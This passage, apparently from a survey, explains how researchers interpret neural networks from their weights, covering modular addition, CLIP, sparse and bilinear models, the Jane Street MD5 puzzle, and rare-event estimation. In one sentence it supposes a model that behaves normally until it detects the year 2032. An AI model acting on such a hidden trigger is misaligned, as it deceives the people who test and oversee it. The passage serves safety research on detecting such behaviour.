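4. The network adds up the results for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One value of k isn't enough because it leaves near-ties. In the example, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 for k = 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 for k = 35. If all five values counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

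The evidence for each step came from different places.

| Step | From the weights | From activations | From ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn numbers into waves | Only 6 of 56 frequencies have a noticeable size in the embedding matrix | Attention and neuron activity rise and fall regularly as a and b change | – |
| 2. Find the angle of the sum | Each head's attention scores closely follow a wave of one frequency | For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in waves of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance | Putting the formulas in place of these neurons raises the loss by only 3% |
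| 3. Compare with each answer | Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, account for nearly all of the output matrix | Along these directions, the neurons' activity closely matches the waves of a + b | Removing these directions makes the network worse than guessing |
| 4. Add the frequencies | The output matrix contains all five frequencies | Five cosine terms explain 95% of the variance in the logits | Removing any one of the five does serious harm, while removing everything else lowers the loss by 70% |

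The weights gave the clearest evidence at the two ends of the network. In the middle, where the ReLU neurons are, Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to recorded activations instead of deriving them from the weights. Even the simple form of the output matrix depended on running the network. It omits the direct connection around the MLP layer because removing that connection left the accuracy unchanged.

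The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues could record it running on all of them, so their account could not fail on an untested input. Recordings of a language model can't cover every possible input.

The account also helped explain *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts getting new ones right. Nanda and colleagues ablated parts of the network at different points in its training. They found that the wave mechanism grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data. The loss on new examples hardly moved during this period, so ordinary test runs did not reveal the mechanism forming in the weights. That loss dropped only afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised.

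Four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings. Modular addition remains a standard test case. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for example, examines how a network without attention learns such waves from random starting weights.

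### Reading CLIP without images

Gentile and colleagues apply the output-value half of this approach to the image side of CLIP, a far larger network. Their method splits each head's W_O W_V matrix into pairs of directions, and each output direction then needs a name. The simplest way is to pick the closest phrases from a list, but this tends to give several versions of one idea and miss the rest. A direction for "a red apple" might come out as just "red". If phrases are instead picked only to reconstruct the direction accurately, they often have little to do with each other.

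As a compromise, their algorithm picks the phrase closest to the direction, subtracts the part of the direction that this phrase explains, and looks for another phrase that fits the remainder. From the second phrase on, it also favours phrases similar in meaning to those already chosen. For one direction, it chose "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For another, it chose "two girls", "two combatants" and "comedy duos", which suggests that the second direction represents the number two.

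Gentile and colleagues studied the last four of the network's 24 layers, which contain 4,096 directions (16 heads per layer and 64 directions per head). When they replaced the last layer's directions with reconstructions built from the phrases, the network classified images almost as well as before. No method reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 phrases per direction.

The more practical test was whether the names could guide changes to the network. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their natural habitats, which misleads a classifier that relies on the background. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to pick out the directions whose names concerned backgrounds, then set their strength to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest group of images. Removing the same number of random directions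 lowered accuracy slightly. An earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations on a large image collection reached 81.8% and 68.0%, so the labels from weights were at least as useful here.

Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening directions relevant to a task improved classification by at most one percentage point on three datasets. An edit meant to make the network return safe captions for unsafe images raised the success rate from 38.9% to 40.4%, whereas a version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 62.3%.

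Comparing two weight files may be a better use of the method. After Gentile and colleagues trained CLIP further on pictures of flowers, the strongest directions in the difference between the old and new weights had names such as "alpine flowers". Someone without access to the training data could use this to learn what a model's extra training was about.

The method is "data-free" in that it produces its labels without data. To check the labels, Gentile and colleagues retrieved matching images from a large collection and had an AI model rate how well they matched. They left the query-key matrices and the MLP layers to future work.

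### Replacing the nonlinearity

If nonlinear functions are the main obstacle, a designer can choose ones that are easier to analyse. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. For example, a neuron with the sums x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ outputs x₁² − x₂². This formula holds for every input, whereas two ReLU neurons gave four formulas and a rule for choosing among them.

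Any output of such a layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, so a single matrix of pair weights describes it completely. An eigenvalue calculation rewrites this matrix as a set of patterns:

output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern to compare with the input, and each λ is the importance of that pattern. The expression is exactly equivalent to the layer, and a researcher can shorten the expression by dropping patterns with a small λ.

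In a network that recognises handwritten digits, only a few patterns mattered for each digit, and the most important ones looked like pieces of that digit. Two of the patterns for 5 detected its top stroke at different heights. In networks trained without safeguards against overfitting, some patterns were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used the patterns to design masks that, when added to an image, made the network misread the digit. They designed the masks without running the network, though they had to run it to measure the masks' effect.

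Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge whose answer they could check. A classifier had learned to label images by their similarity to a hidden picture of a "1", or to its negative, and the task was to work out this rule. Earlier solvers had needed the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues' method doesn't work on the original network, so they solved an easier version of the challenge by training a bilinear network on the same task. That network's most important pattern showed the hidden picture.

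Reading a language model's weights required data again, because the outputs of its middle layers don't have names such as "digit 5", as an image classifier's outputs do. Pearce and colleagues took names from sparse autoencoders trained on activations, then used the weights to see how the learned features combine. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a feature that becomes active when a word such as "not" appears with a negative sentiment, and that then favours positive words. Two patterns predicted its activity fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. They say they picked this example because it was clear. They also think the approach could plausibly lead to provable bounds on a layer's outputs.

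In tests, models with bilinear layers matched ordinary ones when trained for the same time and did marginally worse when trained on the same amount of data.

### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers keep the usual nonlinear functions but have far fewer connections to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the training procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens.

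One task is to close quoted text with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. The whole mechanism has only nine connections.

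The researchers found it by running the model many times. An automatic procedure searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task, with every other part fixed at its average activation over the training text. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The researchers then studied three tasks by hand, spending roughly a day on each, and used activation patching to check their descriptions. They hope that researchers will eventually be able to work without the task data. The main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough to check one by one.

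A second circuit closes a list of lists with two brackets instead of one. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists, which they had not yet tested, would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism.

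Most of the surviving weights still lack a short explanation, however. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time, noted where in a body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on fresh text while applying to no more than half of all positions. By their strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model and 9.6% in another sparse model had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models, so sparse training clearly helps.

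Gao and colleagues don't expect these sparse models to match the capability of leading systems, because they are very inefficient to train and use. They struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried to explain an existing ordinary model by linking a sparse model to it, but that work was preliminary.

### Known ends and a short path between them

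Reading weights worked best where the researcher already knew what the numbers meant at one or both ends of a calculation. In the attention-only models, the tables go from tokens to tokens. The digit classifier goes from pixels to ten named digits, and CLIP's text encoder can match directions to words. The path between the ends was also short or simple, consisting of one attention layer, a single matrix or a bilinear layer. Where the path included ordinary neurons, as in modular addition and the sparse transformers, the researchers knew which task they were looking for and ran the network to work out the intermediate steps.

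A middle layer of a large language model has none of these advantages. Its inputs and outputs have no names, many nonlinear layers separate it from the tokens, and it contributes to more tasks than anyone has listed. Sparse autoencoders can supply names, as they did for the story model, but training them requires running the model.

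## A hand-built network that computes a hash function

The trading firm Jane Street once published a neural network as a puzzle. Solvers received a file containing every weight and had to work out what the network did. The network takes a short text and returns a number, which is 0 for almost every text. The puzzle included one example, the input "vegetable dog", which gives 0. Jane Street suggested on the puzzle page that solvers start with the last two layers.

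Solvers therefore learned almost nothing from the output of ordinary runs. A common way to find an unusual input is to calculate which small changes would raise the output, make them, and repeat. Jane Street designed the network to defeat this search. Small changes leave the output at 0, so the search has no direction to follow. Jane Street's account of the puzzle describes how a university student named Alex eventually solved it.

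### An equality test in the last two layers

Alex could tell immediately that the network hadn't been trained, because its weights were all whole numbers. Someone had designed it to do a specific calculation.

The last layer has 48 inputs in three groups of 16, with weights of 1, −2 and 1. The layer before it computes the same 16 values three times, with biases that differ by 1 from one group to the next. Alex worked out that the two layers compare 16 computed bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255) with 16 bytes stored in the biases. For a computed byte v and a stored byte x, the test is

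ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a later write-up, gives the first stored byte as 199. The test for that byte works like this:

| Computed byte v | ReLU(v − 200) | ReLU(v − 199) | ReLU(v − 198) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 205 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

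If v is smaller than x, all three terms are zero. If v is larger by d, the result is (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1), which is also zero. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 when every byte matches and 0 otherwise, even if 15 bytes match.

Alex now had a narrower problem, which was to find a text that makes the rest of the network produce those 16 bytes.

### From two million nodes to a stalled solver

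The network has 2,721 layers of weights, according to the later write-up. Alex spent hours tracing connections without finding a part he could understand. He then rewrote the network as a system of equations, with an extra variable for each ReLU to record whether it was on or off, and ran a solver on it, which did not finish.

He decided to shrink the problem first, using a few rules that don't change what the network computes:

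- A neuron with a single incoming connection of weight 1 just copies a value, so it can merge with the neuron it copies. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons did nothing else.
- If all of a neuron's incoming weights are positive and its bias isn't negative, its sum can't be negative. The ReLU then has no effect, and the neuron's inputs can connect directly to the next layer.
- Two neurons in the same layer with identical inputs can become one.

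Applying such rules repeatedly reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

Next, Alex worked through the layers and calculated the range of values each neuron could take. Many could only be 0 or 1. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the neuron computes a logical "and". Because the ranges were so small, he could restate the problem using yes/no variables, one for each value each neuron might take. He gave 200,000 of these variables to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a consistent set of yes/no answers. After a day it had cut them to 20,000, and then it made no more progress.

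Static inspection had given Alex a much smaller version of the problem, but he still didn't know what the network was for.

### Finding the hash function

Alex then thought about the puzzle's designer, much as Itay Yona advises reverse engineers to think like a program's author. A SAT solver could probably have handled random weights, so the designer must have chosen a function that is hard to run backwards. The standard example is a hash function, which turns a text into a short string of bytes called a hash. Calculating a text's hash is easy, but finding a text with a given hash is meant to be infeasible.

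The widths of the network's layers supported this idea. When Alex plotted them, he saw a pattern of length 48 that repeated exactly 32 times. He asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and found that nearly all of them do. This was weak evidence because it didn't distinguish one hash function from another, and MD5, the function he eventually identified, is usually described as having 64 steps.

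Alex identified the function by running the network on some strings, calculating several common hashes of each with ordinary programs, and comparing the results with the activations in the second-to-last layer. Only MD5 matched those activations, and the network's final output was no help in these runs.

In hindsight, the number of stored bytes was also a clue. The last two layers check 16 bytes, the length of an MD5 hash, whereas SHA-256, a newer hash function, produces 32.

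### A bug in long inputs

A match on some strings didn't prove that the network always computes MD5, and Alex noticed that the network gives the wrong hash for inputs longer than about 32 characters. He spent two days tracing this flaw, hoping it would offer a way to run the function backwards.

He had Google's Gemini model write an ordinary MD5 program and recorded the values of its variables as it ran. He then searched the network's 32 blocks for neurons that took the same values, to identify which neurons stood for which variables. With the neurons labelled, he could run a long input and find where the network first departed from the program.

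The fault was in the first seven layers, which count the length of the input in bits and store it in four bytes. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits. A byte can't hold more than 255, so the first two bytes should be 128 and 1 (128 + 1 × 256 = 384). The network instead put 384 in the first byte. When it converted that number to binary, the upper seven bits came out as 1 and the lowest as 130.

Alex wrote to Jane Street about the bug and learned that it was unintentional. The designer's description of the network was therefore wrong for long inputs, and Alex found the error by comparing the network with a program that followed the description.

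### Knowing the function doesn't invert it

The bug didn't help Alex reverse MD5, but he could read the target hash from the biases and knew which function had produced it, so he just had to guess texts until one had the right hash. The network accepts up to 55 characters, which allows far too many texts to try them all, but small hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most popular words without success, but a longer word list contained the answer.

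*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* gives the answer as "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. It reports that the hash and a full run of the network both confirmed this, but two copies of the hash it prints differ by one digit. It also claims that the solution takes about a second and doesn't need the 2,719 layers before the last two. That is true only for someone who already knows those layers compute MD5, and the write-up appeared after the solution was public.

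This puzzle shows how the three senses of "reveal" differ. The weights determined the answer in principle, because they fix which texts produce a 1. The graph reductions and solvers failed to make the answer practical to compute. The equality test let Alex understand two layers from their weights, and the runs let him understand the whole network. It computes the MD5 hash of a text and compares it with a stored one. Knowing this is enough to predict the output for any short input, but it doesn't make the winning input any easier to calculate. To find that input, Alex needed a hint about what sort of phrase a person would choose, and a list of English words.

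### Language models as readers of weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what small networks do from their weights. For example, it identified a network that had learned to play the video game Pong, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Takehi and his collaborators use the term "weight-space programming" for language models reading and writing weights.

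In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed tested the part of this claim about reading weights on a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. Other researchers have trained language models specifically to describe weights, but Opus 5.5 is a general-purpose model. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Opus 5.5 all the weights as text, rounded to three decimal places. The prompt described the layers but didn't name the dataset or the classes. Opus 5.5 had no calculator and couldn't run the networks.

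For most networks, Ahmed asked which dataset the network had learned from, but for the satellite network in the last row, he asked what the images showed.

| Training images | Accuracy of the network | Answer from Opus 5.5 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos of animals and vehicles), two networks | 82% | CIFAR-10 both times | 90%, 92% |
| CIFAR-10 with the outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10, with the wrong class names | 72% |
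| CIFAR-10 with the weights shuffled | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters), two networks | 98% | MNIST (handwritten digits) both times | 80%, 85% |
| Cats and dogs, two networks | 88% | CIFAKE (real and artificial photos), then cats and dogs | 30%, 35% |
| Fast food, three networks | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 all three times | 45%, 50%, 60% |
| SAT-6 (satellite images) | 99.6% | Animal photos | 70% |

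Opus 5.5 correctly worked out that certain networks had stopped training after about three steps, and it found a pattern in the last layer of the CIFAR-10 networks that separates vehicles from animals. The prompt described the images of Japanese characters as colour, but Opus 5.5 correctly inferred that they were greyscale from how similar the red, green and blue weights were. This inference isn't fully reliable, since two of the fast-food networks would have passed the same test.

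The reordered network is the most informative case. In CIFAR-10's standard order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which didn't affect the network's accuracy. Opus 5.5 found the group's new position from the weights but named the classes from its memory of the standard order, so it mistook automobiles for deer and trucks for horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

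Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake with the satellite network, where it labelled the output for trees "frog". Opus 5.5 and Alex both guessed from background knowledge, but Alex could run the network to test his guess. Running the satellite network on a few photographs of forests and frogs would probably have exposed the error.

Opus 5.5 reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. Ahmed points out that it may be impossible for anyone to follow 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply, so the results don't show that a language model could never follow them. He also ran most of the tests only once.

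Calculation tools may help a great deal. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) let language models analyse weights with numerical software while a monitor watched for attempts to run the network. The ten reading tasks included naming the game a network had learned and finding the induction heads in a transformer. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.928. The tasks differ from Ahmed's, so the gap between the two studies' results can't be attributed to the tools alone.

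### Written and trained weights

Language models can also write a network's weights directly, which lets us compare networks that have a designer with networks that don't. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball to break bricks. Only about 4% of the network's weights were nonzero. Without running the network, Astra and Opus 5.5 then each translated it into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. According to both programs, two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

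Trained networks were much harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT experiments, and Astra mostly recovered where things were on the board but not how the game worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player has to hit the mole, using the action that normally means "do nothing". A person can also see the positions in a simple heat map of the first layer's weights. The comparison with Breakout isn't quite fair, because the models could use Python to analyse the written network but had no tools for the trained ones.

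Still, written weights look very different from trained ones. Nearly all the weights in a trained Breakout network were nonzero, with a typical size of 0.08. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 transformers with written weights and found that 99% of the numbers were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Alex's reductions depended on this regularity. In a trained network, a weight is hardly ever exactly 1 and two neurons hardly ever have identical inputs, so the same rules would remove very little.

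Training may not find the methods a designer would choose. MD5 repeatedly adds numbers modulo 2³², and Jane Street built this operation from logic gates that carry digits from one column to the next, using about 20 layers for each addition. The trained network that Nanda and colleagues studied also did modular addition, but it used sine and cosine waves, so someone looking for carried digits in its weights wouldn't have found any.

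A trained network is easier to investigate than Jane Street's in one respect, though. The usual training methods follow small changes in the output, so a search for unusual inputs can normally follow such changes too.

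## Proving and estimating behaviour without running the network

Once Alex knew that Jane Street's network computes MD5, he could predict its output for any short text without running it. Developers usually want to know about a whole range of inputs, such as how often a network is right or does something dangerous. They normally measure this by running the network on many inputs and counting. A calculation from the weights can sometimes give a guarantee that sampling can't, or match sampling's accuracy with less computation.

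### Proving how often a network is right

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to try them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

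The weights show how the models find the largest number. The query-key table gives larger numbers higher attention scores, and the output-value table copies whatever number the head attends to. When a number increases by 1, its score rises by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. For the input 12, 50, 49, 7, the head therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 50, 23% to 49 and almost none to the others, so the model answers 50.

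Gross and colleagues turned this understanding into proofs. Each proof is a calculation on the weights, plus a mathematical argument that the result can never be higher than the model's true accuracy. They compared 102 ways of doing the calculation, including these:

- The brute-force proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy.
- The three-number proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The effects of the other numbers add up, so if the model is right with each of them separately, it is also right with a mixture.
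- The two-number proofs never examine three numbers together. They check pairs and assume the worst about how the results combine.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Three-number | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two-number | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Two-number, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
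| Two-number, with a simplified query-key table | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the model completely, assuming the proof's account of the model's structure is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. In general, the proofs that left less unexplained were also shorter. Gross and colleagues couldn't much shorten the part that deals with the output-value table. They could see that the table copies numbers, but not how its matrices do this.

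The averaging trick doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. Suppose a total is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. The first term is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and the second is the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each term gives a bound of 0, because those values can't occur together. The trick moves the part of the second term that depends on y into the first, and the bound becomes 10.

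The guarantees were also tighter when the interpretation was more accurate. Some of the short proofs replace the query-key table with a simpler one in which only the size of the attended number counts. This simplification is nearly accurate because the strongest direction in the table is about 620 times stronger than the next. The ratio varied between models, and models with a larger ratio had tighter guarantees, even among proofs of the same length. For one group of proofs, the ratio accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

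### Why small errors ruin a proof

The simplified table leaves small errors, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up against the right answer. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each push a score up or down by 0.1. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof that doesn't establish their directions has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model will almost always be right, but the proof can't guarantee it.

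Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified the separate matrices that make up the query-key table instead of the finished table. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, the problem should get worse in larger models, which have more layers and more unexplained parts. Their models had no MLP layers. They also say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into how the models work.

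Sampling is also hard to improve on for estimating average accuracy. Running one of these models on 10,000 random inputs would typically measure its accuracy to within 0.03 percentage points. The proof's advantage is certainty, because its guarantee covers inputs nobody has tried.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Sampling does much worse on rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion. With a million random inputs, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 0.1%. A billion inputs will produce one case on average, but there is a 37% chance that they produce none. A tester needs about 3 billion inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, and about 100 billion to measure its frequency to within roughly 10%.

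Rare behaviour still matters, because a widely used model may receive billions of inputs and the circumstances that cause the behaviour may become common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also funded the work on compact proofs. The Center wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's structure. Because its estimates don't have to be guarantees, it can treat unexplained errors as unrelated instead of assuming the worst. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how knowing the structure could reduce the number of samples needed. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is one in 10¹⁸. A tester who knows this structure can measure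 each condition separately with about 3 million samples in total, whereas waiting for all three to occur together would take about 10¹⁸. This reduction depends on the conditions being independent.

The Center conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its "matching sampling principle", there is always a short explanation of a network's structure that lets an algorithm estimate the average output as accurately as sampling, in the same time. The algorithm must work by deduction. If it checks 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time, it can't conclude that the output is usually 1 unless it has a structural reason.

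These explanations aren't meant for people. The Alignment Research Center expects that they may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. The programme is concerned with only one of the three senses of "reveal", namely what is practical to compute.

### Averages without samples

The Center's clearest success so far is with MLPs whose weights are random, as they are before training. The two-neuron network from the first section shows the basic idea. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then x₁ − x₂ also follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 2. For a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the average after a ReLU is

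m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. This gives 0.564 for the first neuron. The second neuron's sum has an average of −3 and a variance of 2, so its average activation is 0.009. The average output is therefore 2 × 0.564 + 0.009 = 1.137, and nobody has run the network. An estimate from 10,000 runs would typically be off by about 0.017.

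This answer is exact because there is only one hidden layer. A second layer would receive activations that don't follow a bell curve, since a ReLU never gives a negative number. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle deeper networks with a method called cumulant propagation. One of its simpler versions works like this:

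1. Start with the average of each input and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two numbers rise and fall together.
2. Use the layer's weights to calculate the averages and covariances of the neurons' sums. This step adds no new error.
3. Pretend that each sum follows a bell curve, and calculate its average and variance after the ReLU.
4. For each pair of neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is active and by the probability that the second is active. This gives an approximate covariance after the ReLU.
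5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then apply the output weights and read off the averages.

The bell curve is a good approximation in a wide random network because each sum adds many weakly related terms. More detailed versions of the method also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how groups of three or four activations depart from a bell curve. They are more accurate in wide networks but take more computation.

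Wu and colleagues proved that their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy for a network of fixed depth and width n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies when the required error is small enough. They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With equal computation, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

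"Compute" here means the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the method was often slower than sampling, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to unoptimised code.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test for whether a neuron's sum exceeded 3, so that the average became the probability of exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. A sample of that size would contain no such events 99% of the time.

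Depth remains a problem because the method's errors grow from layer to layer and sampling's don't. The Center later ran a public contest on random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. One entrant, a security engineer who writes as jamesrahenry, reported in August 2026 that formulas alone had lost to refined sampling in the first phase. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed about fifth. Several of the strongest published methods combined the two approaches by identifying which neurons were always on or always off, then using samples for the uncertain ones. These details come from that one entrant's account, written before the organisers had released results on the networks they kept hidden.

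### Rare outputs in language models

Language models are harder, because text doesn't follow a bell curve and the networks are trained. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods for estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and built each input by drawing tokens independently from one of eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model.

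The reference values for the true probabilities come from 4.3 billion runs per source. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token, using importance sampling, which draws the relevant inputs more often than normal and then corrects for it. Suppose a token appears only when the input contains two particular words, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The token's true probability is then one in 100 million. If the tester raises each word's probability to one in ten, the token appears about once in 100 runs. Each word is now 1,000 times too common, so each appearance counts as a millionth of a case, and the estimate is still one in 100 million. One method adjusts each position in the text separately. The other changes one token at a time in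 a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

The other two methods extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs. The better of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final activation into two uncorrelated parts. It combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The other method, which is simpler, fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

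All four methods run the model, so none works from weights alone. The table gives their average errors. A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
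| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, the search methods did better in models of every size, with exceptions such as Spanish text in the one-layer model, where Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat both. Giving that method many more runs helped only up to a point, so its main fault was treating the two parts of the activation as independent when they were only uncorrelated.

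Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise how Wu and Hilton scored estimation methods. The error measure is infinite when a method estimates a probability of zero, as the search methods often do when they find nothing. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite and a new method that approaches the rare event in stages. For example, nine stages that each have a probability of one in ten give an overall probability of one in a billion.

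The new method moves through possible activations instead of possible texts. In the one-layer and four-layer models, it had smaller errors than the strongest earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method relies on a fitted description of what the model's activations normally look like, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of that description.

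Wu and Hilton still prefer methods that don't search, partly because a search can be hopeless. They give the example of a network that computes the hash function SHA-256. Searching for an input that produces a given hash would fail, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if one treats the output as random. They also hope to train models to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous output. With a search method, this means training on the bad inputs it finds, which developers already do. A method that doesn't search might reduce bad behaviour that nobody has managed to trigger.

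### Networks that have learned something

The results on random MLPs may not carry over to trained networks, which are the ones people use. Training gives the weights a structure that makes a network useful or dangerous. The method relies on activations staying close to a bell curve, and a trained network may depend on the deviations the method leaves out.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each small change that training makes to the weights. The Center suspects that the algorithm will need extra information, which it calls "advice", about which departures from the bell curve have become important. A second program would build up this advice during training.

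So far this is mostly a plan. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the output weights are trained. It didn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

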